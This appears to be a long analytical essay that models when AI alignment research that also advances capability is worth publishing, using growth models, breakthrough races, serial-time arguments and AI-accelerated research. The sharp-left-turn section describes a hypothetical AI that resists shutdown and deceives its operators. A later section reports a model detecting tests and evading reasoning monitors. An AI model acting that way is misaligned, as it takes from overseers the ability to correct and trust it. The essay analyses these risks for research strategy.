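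Economists have long modelled research as a growing stock of knowledge. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to models in which a larger research effort makes the economy grow faster, because data from industrialised countries didn't fit this. In Jones's alternative, long-run growth depends on factors such as how fast the population grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same model to AI. If we write *K* for the stock of knowledge and *L* for the number of researchers, to avoid confusion with *A* and *C*, the equation is

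new knowledge per year = *L*^λ × *K*^(1 − β).

The exponent λ allows for duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is ½, because people get in each other's way or find the same things. With λ at ½, 100 research groups produce 10 units a year and 101 produce 10.05. The extra group adds 0.05 units, half of the average group's 0.1, although its publications may look as good as everyone else's. Counting a group's output therefore exaggerates both *a* and *c*. The error cancels out of the ratio if duplication is equally bad in both fields. But if capability researchers duplicate one another more, perhaps because rival companies keep similar work secret, the true *c* is smaller relative to *a* than it appears.

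The other exponent, β, describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage each year. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage falls unless the number of researchers rises. Bloom and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that ideas were getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more effort. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

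Whether this rules out a constant *a* or *c* depends on the units. Tadepalli shows that *K*^β grows in proportion to all the research effort so far, once we allow for duplication, so effort adds up even when percentage improvements don't. We can therefore keep *c* constant by defining it as the amount of other people's capability research that a paper replaces, but not by defining it as an improvement on some measure of performance.

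When β = 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount of knowledge every year. If the stock of knowledge is 100 and the world adds 10 a year, a paper that increases the stock by 10% replaces one year's work. Once the stock reaches 200, another 10% increase adds 20 and replaces two years' work. Two papers with the same headline result can therefore have different values of *c*. The same is true of *a*, and some alignment results may also stop working as models grow stronger.

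### Inputs to AI research

Treating knowledge as a single stock leaves out differences between kinds of research. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this conclusion, Tadepalli treats research as a large set of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, if AI systems did half of all research tasks in unlimited quantity, total research could rise at most about sixfold. At 0, where tasks are strict complements, it could only double, as human researchers moved to the remaining half. The 0.61 comes from an existing economic model of automation rather than a direct measurement of AI research.

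Attempts to measure substitution directly have produced contradictory results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers and computing power replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

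But experiments need more computing power as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of nearly full-scale experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean strict complements. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a guess based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and would like companies to publish what they spend on experiments in different areas over time.

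*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Cobb–Douglas, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour because labour makes up around 70% of research and development costs. Ten times as much labour then gives about five times as much research effort. With the same weight, an elasticity of 2.58 gives 6.6 times as much effort, and an elasticity of zero gives no increase. A paper that supplies capability researchers with cheap extra labour could therefore have a large *c* or one near zero, depending on whether computing power already limits their research.

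The same problem arises inside AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe an algorithm made of two necessary processes, whose total compute is the sum of what each process uses. If both start out using the same amount, making one process ten times as efficient makes the whole algorithm 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to the same process adds only 9%. A capability paper on that process therefore has a much smaller *c* if someone else has already improved it, and a larger *c* if they have improved the other process instead.

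### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. For problems like this, the Global Priorities Project proposes a deliberately crude model. The problem stays unsolved until the resources spent on it reach some unknown threshold, and each doubling of resources is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. If the threshold lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance that an amount *z* is enough is

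ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

With a range from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The researcher-year after the hundredth adds about 0.14 points, and the one after the thousandth adds a tenth of that. (These are chances judged before the work begins; if the first hundred years bring no solution, the next one has a slightly better chance of about 0.22%.)

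These diminishing returns come from uncertainty about *A* and don't affect *a*. Each researcher-year still brings the total one researcher-year closer to the threshold, so anyone who knows *R* can keep using it as the benchmark.

For someone unsure of *R*, though, the benchmark changes. In the earlier example, *R* was equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the benchmark was 0.125 because the researcher thought *A* was three times as likely to be close to 150 as to 50. If every doubling is equally likely to contain *A*, then *A* is three times as likely to be close to 50 as to 150, and the benchmark falls to (3 × 0.05 + 0.15)/4 = 0.075. A researcher with very little idea how hard alignment is should therefore be more willing to publish than the plain average of 0.1 suggests.

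The model is less suitable for someone who knows more about the problem. Solving alignment might require a thousand researcher-years of predictable, repetitive work on top of the unknown part, in which case the early years would have no chance of being enough. There might also be a slow but certain method, which would limit how difficult the problem could be. Or the problem might be impossible, so all these chances of success need to be multiplied by the probability that it isn't.

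Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a broader claim about whole research fields. Because a field has many different problems and people tend to take the easiest opportunities first, progress should grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If resources increase exponentially, results then arrive at a steady rate. New drugs in the United States roughly fit this pattern, since approvals have risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, although other explanations are possible. Cotton-Barratt considers the law an approximation that fails at the very start and end of a field. Returns may be higher at the start, and one study of leading contributors to young fields found that their number grew with the square root of the total instead.

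The law gives some support to the assumption that the world ratio stays constant. If resources for alignment and capability both grow exponentially, each field produces results at a constant rate, so *R* stays the same even if one field grows faster than the other. This would not hold if progress came in sudden discoveries, or if funding for one field rose sharply or collapsed.

Growth in the field counts against a constant *a*, however. One extra researcher-year increases the work in a field of 100 researcher-years by 1%. If other people later bring the total to 10,000, that year makes a difference of only 0.01%, because they would have found most of its results anyway. Likewise, *c* shrinks as capability research grows. But if alignment research grows a hundredfold before the trigger and capability research only tenfold, a paper's ratio at the trigger is a tenth of what it was on publication.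 Early alignment papers may therefore deserve less credit than their ratios on publication suggest, unless they helped the field grow.

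## Does the rule survive if progress comes in breakthroughs?

In Model 1 both totals climb in small steps. But alignment might instead depend on a single insight, so that nothing works until someone has it, however many papers the field publishes. Capability may jump too, if someone finds a much better way to train AI systems. Comparing the ratios of ordinary papers would then seem pointless.

Much of the rule survives if progress comes in breakthroughs, because a paper can still add to the chance of one, and that chance builds up smoothly even when discoveries come suddenly. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration.

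### One insight or nothing

Suppose alignment needs one insight, which arrives at random at a constant rate of λ a year, and the trigger is *T* years away. The chance that nobody finds the insight in time is exp(−λ*T*), so the chance of success is 1 − exp(−λ*T*). With λ = 0.05 and *T* = 10, this is 39.3%.

A researcher now has a paper with a small chance *p* of being the solution, but publishing it would bring the trigger forward by Δ*t* years. If the researcher publishes, the world fails only if the paper isn't the solution and nobody else finds one in the time that remains. The chance of this is (1 − *p*) × exp(−λ(*T* − Δ*t*)), which is lower than before if

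−ln(1 − *p*) > λΔ*t*.

When *p* is small, the left side is almost equal to *p*. The paper therefore helps if its chance of being the solution is greater than the chance that everyone else would have found one in the time it takes away. With *p* = 0.01 and Δ*t* = 0.1, the left side is 0.01005 and the right side is 0.005, and the chance of success rises by about 0.3 percentage points. If the same paper took away 0.3 years, the chance would fall by about 0.3 points. The two effects balance at 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

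This is the ratio rule again, with alignment measured in accumulated chance (on the logarithmic scale that lets independent chances add up) and capability measured in years. The world ratio *R* is λ. If λ changes over time, the rule uses its value just before the trigger, as it does with *R*. *T* affects only how much the paper matters. With forty years left, the chance of success is already 86%, and the paper that brings the trigger forward by 0.1 years adds only 0.07 percentage points.

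The calculation also helps assess the deep pessimist's proposal to delay all research and wait for a stroke of luck. If the luck has to be a research insight, and a hundred researchers are equally likely to have it, one researcher's work for a year has a λ/100 chance of producing it. That work is worth publishing if it brings the trigger forward by less than a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days. This limit is the same whether λ is 0.05 or 0.0005, so pessimism alone doesn't determine whether to delay. The case for delay is strongest when the luck would come from outside alignment research. If nine-tenths of the hope lies outside research, perhaps in governments agreeing to stop, the limit falls to about nine hours.

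Uncertainty about λ makes the test easier to pass. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2, and a paper has *p* = 0.01 and Δ*t* = 0.2 either way. At the average rate of 0.105, the lost time would do about twice as much harm as the paper does good. But if λ is 0.2, someone will probably find the insight within ten years anyway, so neither the paper nor the lost time matters much. Weighting each rate by the chance that nobody finds the insight in that time lowers the benchmark to about 0.035, which the paper passes.

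### When the dangerous AI also arrives at random

Perhaps nobody can name a date for the trigger either, because building a dangerous AI also takes a breakthrough. Let the alignment insight arrive at rate λ<sub>A</sub> and the dangerous AI at rate λ<sub>C</sub>. Whichever comes first decides the outcome, and alignment comes first with probability

λ<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>C</sub>).

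If alignment breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.05 per year and capability breakthroughs at 0.1, alignment comes first a third of the time. Doubling both rates halves the expected wait for the first breakthrough, from 6.7 years to 3.3, but alignment still comes first a third of the time.

The chance of success depends only on the ratio of the rates, so speeding up, slowing down or halting all research equally doesn't change it. Halting only capability research for a year would raise it from 33.3% to 36.6%. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI makes AI research and development at the company Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. If both rates rose 1.9-fold, the chance of success would stay at 33.3%, but if only λ<sub>C</sub> did, it would fall to 21%.

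A single paper in this race has probability *p* of being the alignment insight and probability *q* of being the breakthrough that leads straight to a dangerous AI. If it is neither, the race goes on as before. Publishing helps if *p*/*q* is greater than λ<sub>A</sub>/λ<sub>C</sub>, which is 0.5 here. With *p* = 1%, publishing raises the chance of success to 33.5% if *q* = 1.5% and lowers it to 33.0% if *q* = 3%.

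So neither one-off discoveries nor an unpredictable trigger overturns the rule. But both models assume that extra researchers raise the rate of discovery, which isn't true of work that takes a fixed number of years. They also assume that discoveries are independent of each other and keep their value.

### Discoveries that depend on one another

Suppose alignment needs two insights, each arriving at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the trigger is again ten years away. Researchers can find them in either order, but neither is useful without the other. Each has a 39.3% chance of arriving in time, so the chance of having both is 39.3% squared, or 15.5%.

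Suppose a paper has a 1% chance of being the first insight, and publishing it loses 0.15 years. If nobody has found either insight, publishing lowers the chance of success by 0.12 percentage points, because the lost time reduces the chances of finding both. If someone already has the second insight, publishing raises the chance of success by 0.15 points. The paper's *p* and Δ*t* are the same in both cases, so the researcher also needs to know what others have found to decide whether to publish.

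The order of the insights may also matter. If nobody can look for the second insight until someone has found the first, the chance of success falls to 9%, and a paper about the second doesn't help until then. A field that needs many linked insights therefore has no fixed benchmark.

### The sharp left turn

A jump in capability can also make earlier alignment results useless. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that performs well on problems far from anything in its training and masters fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its good behaviour to fail at the same moment.

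Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games to follow instructions, to let human operators remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. What it learned about accurate reasoning carries over to new problems, but its willingness to accept shutdown doesn't, and it starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

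His explanation is that many different tasks require the same general thinking skills, so training keeps pushing a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want, and a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but people invented condoms once they could reason about it.

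In the ratio model, the turn wipes out part of the alignment total just before it's needed. Suppose the world will have 100 units of alignment when capability reaches 1,000, but only ten would survive the turn. The relevant ratio is then 0.01 instead of 0.1. A paper with *a* = 2 and *c* = 10 passes the ordinary test, but if neither of its units survives, it only takes away time in which others would have produced 0.1 surviving units. A paper with *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 10 fails the ordinary test but leaves the world better off if all of its alignment survives.

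Someone who expects a sharp left turn can therefore keep the rule by counting only the results that would still hold after it. Those results are hard to identify. Soares predicts that systems will do increasingly well on alignment tests before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He also thinks nearly all current research assumes the problem away, which would make the surviving *R* close to zero. Extra time would then be worth little unless more people started working on the problem.

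People who expect gradual progress doubt there will be a sharp left turn. Soares describes some who think that a larger actor, such as a government, will already have a slightly weaker AI and use it to stop any one system from taking over. He replies that natural selection also worked continuously, yet humans abruptly outdid other animals in speed, altitude and the loads they could carry. Critics usually answer that natural selection wasn't an intelligent designer, or that humans pulled ahead through culture, which gives AI no similar advantage because human culture already exists. An online critic sees the sharp left turn as a remnant of older theories about AI, and thinks that a first jump will rarely bring all the possible gains and that progress will be smoother after it.

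Some also argue that alignment carries over to new situations better than capability does. Byrnes tries to reconcile this with Soares's view in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI and how much it will do on its own. This distinction seems useful because supervisors can correct a system's goals as it improves, whereas a system that learns alone may get better feedback about whether its plans work than about whether anyone wanted them.

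A warning before the turn would also matter, because researchers could then switch to work that would survive it. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists a reply by Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda titled "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming". Soares is less hopeful because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't specify those levels beforehand. His case thus depends heavily on one historical example, and evidence from ordinary AI progress can do little to confirm or refute it.

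### How smooth has capability progress been?

That record can still show whether capability tends to jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Each model's score uses at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

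The best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The record rose from 136.6 that month to 162.5 in June 2026. After the first few months, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months' progress.

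The pace did increase. Epoch AI finds a rate of 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divides the record by date instead, and puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. There may also have been a small jump. In September 2024, the line fitted to reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the others, or about nine months of progress at 6 points a year, but the uncertainty in the two lines is large enough to explain the gap. The faster pace probably matters more for the ratio model than the jump. If alignment research hadn't sped up too, and these points were a fair unit of capability, *R* would have fallen by more than half.

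Single benchmarks look very different. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by late July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard test in early September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the foundation's president calling the result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

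The same model was close to trend on the broad index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives it a score of 167, compared with a trend value of 165.3 for its release date (90% prediction interval: 162.0 to 170.8).

The two results are compatible. An average over many tests hides a jump in any one of them, and a test score can jump even when the underlying ability grows steadily. If a task requires ten correct steps, a system that gets 70% of steps right finishes it 3% of the time, and one that gets 95% right finishes it 60% of the time. A small change in the set-up can also affect a score as much as a new model can. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, which the standard test doesn't allow. A paper that only added this kind of memory could have a large *c* on this benchmark and a small *c* on the index.

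Which record is the better guide depends on the trigger. If a dangerous AI has to be good at nearly everything, the index is more relevant, and it supports the assumption of smooth progress. If one ability is enough, such as designing a pathogen, the trigger could come as suddenly as the rise on ARC-AGI-3. A sudden trigger doesn't break the rule by itself, since the AI in Model 1 also appears all at once when capability reaches *C*. Whether the rule holds depends on whether the steps leading up to the trigger were small.

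### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies have a longer record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at 37 technological trends for the research group AI Impacts. Grace found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the previous rate, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought 2,085 years of progress in how fast a short message could cross the ocean, according to *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*. A later summary, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, covers 38 trends, 15 of which had at least one jump of a century or more. Those 15 include trends whose jumps were less clearly a break with the past.

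These figures exaggerate how common jumps are, because the researchers mostly studied technologies that someone already suspected of having one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big discontinuity. It assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large and clear one, which gives four in 50, or 8%. It considers that even this may be too high.

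The way AI Impacts measures jumps also makes them hard to compare with progress in AI. A jump counts as moderate only if it's worth at least ten years of earlier progress. Ten years of progress is a small change in a field that has barely moved for centuries, but at the recent pace of the Epoch index it would be 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, one commenter pointed out that raising an AI project's budget from $100 million to $1 trillion overnight would have been worth slightly less than four years of progress, at the rate computing power for the largest training runs was then growing. AI could therefore change very suddenly by any practical standard without the change appearing in a study like Grace's.

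A jump in performance can come from many small research contributions. The telegraph cable suddenly cut the time it took to send a message, but only after many people had worked on electricity, insulation and ships. Each of them could have had a modest *c*. The historical cases are better evidence that the results of research can arrive suddenly than that single papers cause most of the change.

### Is there an index for alignment?

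All this evidence concerns capability. Checking whether *R* is steady also requires a record of alignment progress, and the available scores are much less suitable. When Anthropic announced the model Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported an overall level of misaligned behaviour from its own automated tests, and described that level as low and similar to the earlier Opus 4.8's. Like the Epoch index, this gives each model a single number, but it comes from one developer's tests of its own models. It also measures how often a model behaves badly in those tests, not how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved.

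OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the newer model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests are becoming more misleading while the problem gets harder. A flat score could also be read as a success, because keeping a more capable model behaving as well as the last one may take a lot of alignment work. *R* is close to zero on the first reading but could be substantial on the second.

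## What if some alignment work cannot be hurried?

So far, we have assumed that more researchers can finish alignment work sooner. But a line of research may need a certain number of years, called its serial time, however many people join it. A paper that brings the trigger forward leaves fewer years for this research, and extra labour cannot make up for the lost time.

Soares made this argument in 2022 against people who defended their research by saying it advanced alignment more than capability, for example by producing two units of alignment for every one of capability. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up serial time to get results whose absence wasn't holding the field back.

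### The toy model

Soares supposes that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thinks a more realistic picture is 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The other 100 form four pieces of 25 person-years each. Different people can work on the four at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

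If powerful AI is 26 years away, the field has just enough time to succeed, provided that people start all four long pieces within a year. But if a research programme supplies all 900 parallel person-years and brings powerful AI two years closer, only 24 years remain for work that takes 25, and the field fails with 90% of its labour complete.

The programme would do 90% of the remaining alignment work and, if capability advances steadily, 2/26 (7.7%) of the remaining capability work. The first share is nearly 12 times the second, so the programme would easily pass the ratio test that compares them.

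The test fails here because a good outcome requires both 1,000 person-years of labour and 25 years in which to do the slowest part, and *A*, a single number, can't represent both. This problem is worse than the bottleneck between inspecting AI systems and supervising them, because researchers could relieve that bottleneck by switching topics, but switching topics can't give them more calendar time.

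### What a lost year costs

Losing two years causes the field to fail in this example because it has only one year to spare. If powerful AI were 40 years away, the field would have 15 years to spare, and giving up two of them for 900 person-years of work would be well worth it. If powerful AI were 20 years away, the field would fail either way. The lost time changes the outcome only if powerful AI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now.

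A researcher who doesn't know how long the serial work takes, or when the trigger will come, has to weigh these cases. Suppose the field is equally likely to have anything from 20 years too few to 20 years too many. It then has a 50% chance of having enough time, and losing two years reduces that to 45%. Suppose also that the chance of completing the parallel work doesn't depend on the time to spare. If others were certain to complete that work without the programme, the programme lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 45%. But if they had only a 60% chance of completing it, the programme raises the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 45%. If they had a 90% chance, the programme makes no difference to the chance of a good outcome.

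Soares's conclusion therefore requires both that some work is serial and confidence that either other people will do the parallel work in time or the field has very little time to spare even if things go well. Soares holds something close to both views. If the field is equally likely to have anything from 38 years too few to two years too many, its chance of having enough time is only 5%, and losing two years reduces that chance to zero.

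There is still a break-even point for small papers, but it no longer depends on *R* alone. A paper that shortens the available time by one month removes about 0.4% of the chance of having enough time in the first case and about 4% in the second. To be worth publishing, it has to raise the chance of completing the parallel work by a larger percentage. A pessimist should therefore require an increase about ten times as large from the same paper. By contrast, in the earlier model, where a single insight could arrive at any moment, pessimism alone didn't settle whether to delay.

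### Why theory might be serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying the mind of an AI that already exists. With good enough tools for looking inside it, a great many people could each examine a different part. His clearest example of serial work is developing a theory of minds, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. Most current alignment research falls in between, and his rule of thumb is that work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how today's systems behave.

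His evidence comes from the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without spending years alone rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks technical fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough of the technique to understand the problem while still young enough to approach it differently. He sees this pattern in analysis, quantum physics and the mathematical study of mathematics itself. If alignment needs several such rounds, he thinks even 25 years would be fast.

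Soares uses this to answer a capability researcher who plans to push ahead now and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. The researcher argues that alignment will be easier with a real AI to study, and that money and talented people will arrive once the danger is obvious. Soares doubts that much time will remain by then, partly because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once and partly because people will talk themselves into carrying on. Even if the researcher is right about the money and talent, more people can't replace the years of sequential work that the theory needs.

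The argument doesn't count against all alignment work that might advance capability. Soares is more favourable to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to pursue goals, because progress there looks much more serial to him. He also warns that if unusual research does bring powerful AI closer, it is more likely than mainstream research to bring it a lot closer. Someone else would probably have found a mainstream result within months or a few years anyway.

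The historical examples show that some conceptual advances took a long time, but not that they had to. Most of those fields were small, and few people were in a hurry. The examples also don't show whether alignment depends on an advance of this kind.

Yudkowsky (2013) made a similar argument about economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where FAI stands for friendly AI, roughly an aligned one. He thought slower growth would help because unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". A comment in the discussion put the odds of this at between 2:1 and 4:1, on the grounds that many cobbled-together designs might produce an unfriendly AI, while a friendly one depends on insights. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argues that faster growth would help,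 because economic progress should make work in any one area less parallel and so favour projects that parallelise badly. Paul Christiano appears to reject the premise that safety research is less parallel than capability research, according to a reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* that points to an interview with him.

### Replies to the argument

Capability research may have serial parts too. One commenter pointed out that people would then bring powerful AI closer mainly by finishing those parts. If a mixed paper advances only the parallel parts of capability research, it might save a lot of labour but no time, and its *c*, measured in months, would be close to zero. The same commenter guessed that Soares sees little serial work left in capability research, perhaps because he thinks current methods are enough. So the disagreement is partly about how AI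 companies make progress.

Another objected that the examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering is much more parallel, as the speed of wartime technological progress suggests. A defender of the argument replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once researchers have done the serial work of finding a framework, a huge number of engineers could help apply it. On this view, a field gains little by recruiting them earlier.

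A third commenter accepted the conclusion only if success requires a comprehensive theory. A craft of alignment, meaning methods that work without anyone fully understanding why, might be good enough for AI systems up to a certain level of capability. If capability rises slowly, researchers could use those systems to improve the craft before the next level arrives. The long serial pieces would then no longer be needed, and something like the ordinary ratio rule would apply again. But the craft has to stay ahead at every level, and the commenter thought this would probably require people to coordinate to avoid building anything more powerful than they know how to align.

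It is also hard to tell which work is serial. To prioritise it, someone has to recognise which problems are slow and important, and that knowledge may come from parallel research. If a thousand small experiments show that one of the 25-year theories is on the wrong track, they have saved serial time.

One reader wanted Soares to put numbers on the harm, since nearly everything anyone does affects when powerful AI arrives, and other effects may be larger. This reader cared most about the time between people understanding the basic shape of powerful AI and that AI becoming strongly superintelligent, with each doubling of that time worth perhaps 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. Capability research that keeps actual systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen this period. Others asked why such research wouldn't bring the understanding and the superintelligence forward equally,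 or expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone understood it. The request for numbers is fair, because in the calculation above the harm from the same two lost years ranges from modest to the end of all hope, depending on how much time the researcher thinks there is to spare.

### When to do the work

If calendar time matters, so does the date on which someone does the work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how the value of a year's labour changes with its date. Ord, a philosopher, gives one main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate work that others would have done anyway. He thinks specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

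Other kinds of labour are worth more early on. Choosing a better direction, learning skills and making an organisation more efficient all have more effect the sooner people do them. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement might well yield a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. A builder has to complete each storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and deep research may also require a long sequence of steps. Ord is less certain of this factor than of any other. He can't say how many years ahead such work needs to start, and notes that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. Soares's 25 years is more than ten times as long, so the toy model relies heavily on this factor.

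In the toy model, people could leave the parallel work until five years before the trigger, when they would understand the problem better, but they would have to begin the long pieces almost at once. This makes nearsightedness most dangerous for the long pieces, because a field that spends ten years on the wrong theory can't start again. Using a single *a* for a year of research leaves out these differences between the two kinds of work.

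Ord's advice also depends on when powerful AI arrives. He relied on a survey in which experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth before turning to specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for specific research, and anyone who expects powerful AI well before 2040 has less reason to wait.

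### Can AI researchers save calendar time?

Soares expects a few years at most between the first rudimentary general AI and the end of the time available. AI systems might do a great deal of research in those years, but whether they finish the long pieces depends on how they speed it up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) describes an automated workforce that becomes larger, smarter and faster. A larger workforce adds labour, a faster one shortens the steps that consist of thinking, and a smarter one may need fewer steps.

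A larger workforce alone does little to speed up serial work. Chan et al. think that once AI does all AI research, efficiency improvements at today's pace would be enough to make the automated workforce a hundred times larger. In Soares's model, a hundred times as many researchers would still need five years for the parallel pieces and 25 for the serial ones.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that adding researchers can speed up research only so much. Standard growth models allow for duplicated effort, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements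 over several rounds. Useful research effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. One example he gives is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

AI research has at least two such limits. First, some computations in experiments and training runs have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Second, AIs doing research have to coordinate so that they learn from one another's results and don't repeat one another's work. They should be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit.

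Speed is different, because it does save calendar time. The calculation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a share *s* of a serial task has to run at its old pace and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, a task of *T* years takes

*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

For one of the 25-year pieces, this gives the following times in years.

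| Share that keeps its old pace | Rest twice as fast | Rest ten times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 |

A field with only five years left could therefore finish a 25-year piece from the beginning only if at most a fifth of it had to keep the old pace. If people had already been working on it, a much smaller speed-up would be enough. In the toy model, the lost two years leave 24 for a 25-year task. If AI researchers made the whole task go twice as fast during the last year alone, people would complete 23 years' worth before then and two in that year, and finish on time. At ten times the speed, the last six weeks would do. The two lost years are thus fatal only if no such help arrives before the trigger, and the help is no use if it comes purely as extra copies. (It may also speed up capability research,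 which would bring the trigger itself closer.)

It isn't clear how much of alignment theory would keep the old pace. Soares considers this research the hardest for humans to hurry, but it needs few large experiments, so fast AI researchers might speed it up more than work that depends on training runs.

Judging theories may be the slow part, however. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that both optimists and sceptics among its interviewees often expected AI to find generating research ideas harder than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought AI could easily produce many ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. A developer who doesn't yet trust an AI may also want people to check its theory of alignment, and they can check it only as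 fast as they can read.

Such human-only tasks also hold back research as a whole, which is why Tadepalli found at most a sixfold gain from automating half of all tasks. More generally, if people on their own could do *L* units of research in a given time and AI can do a share α of the tasks, the total can't exceed

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

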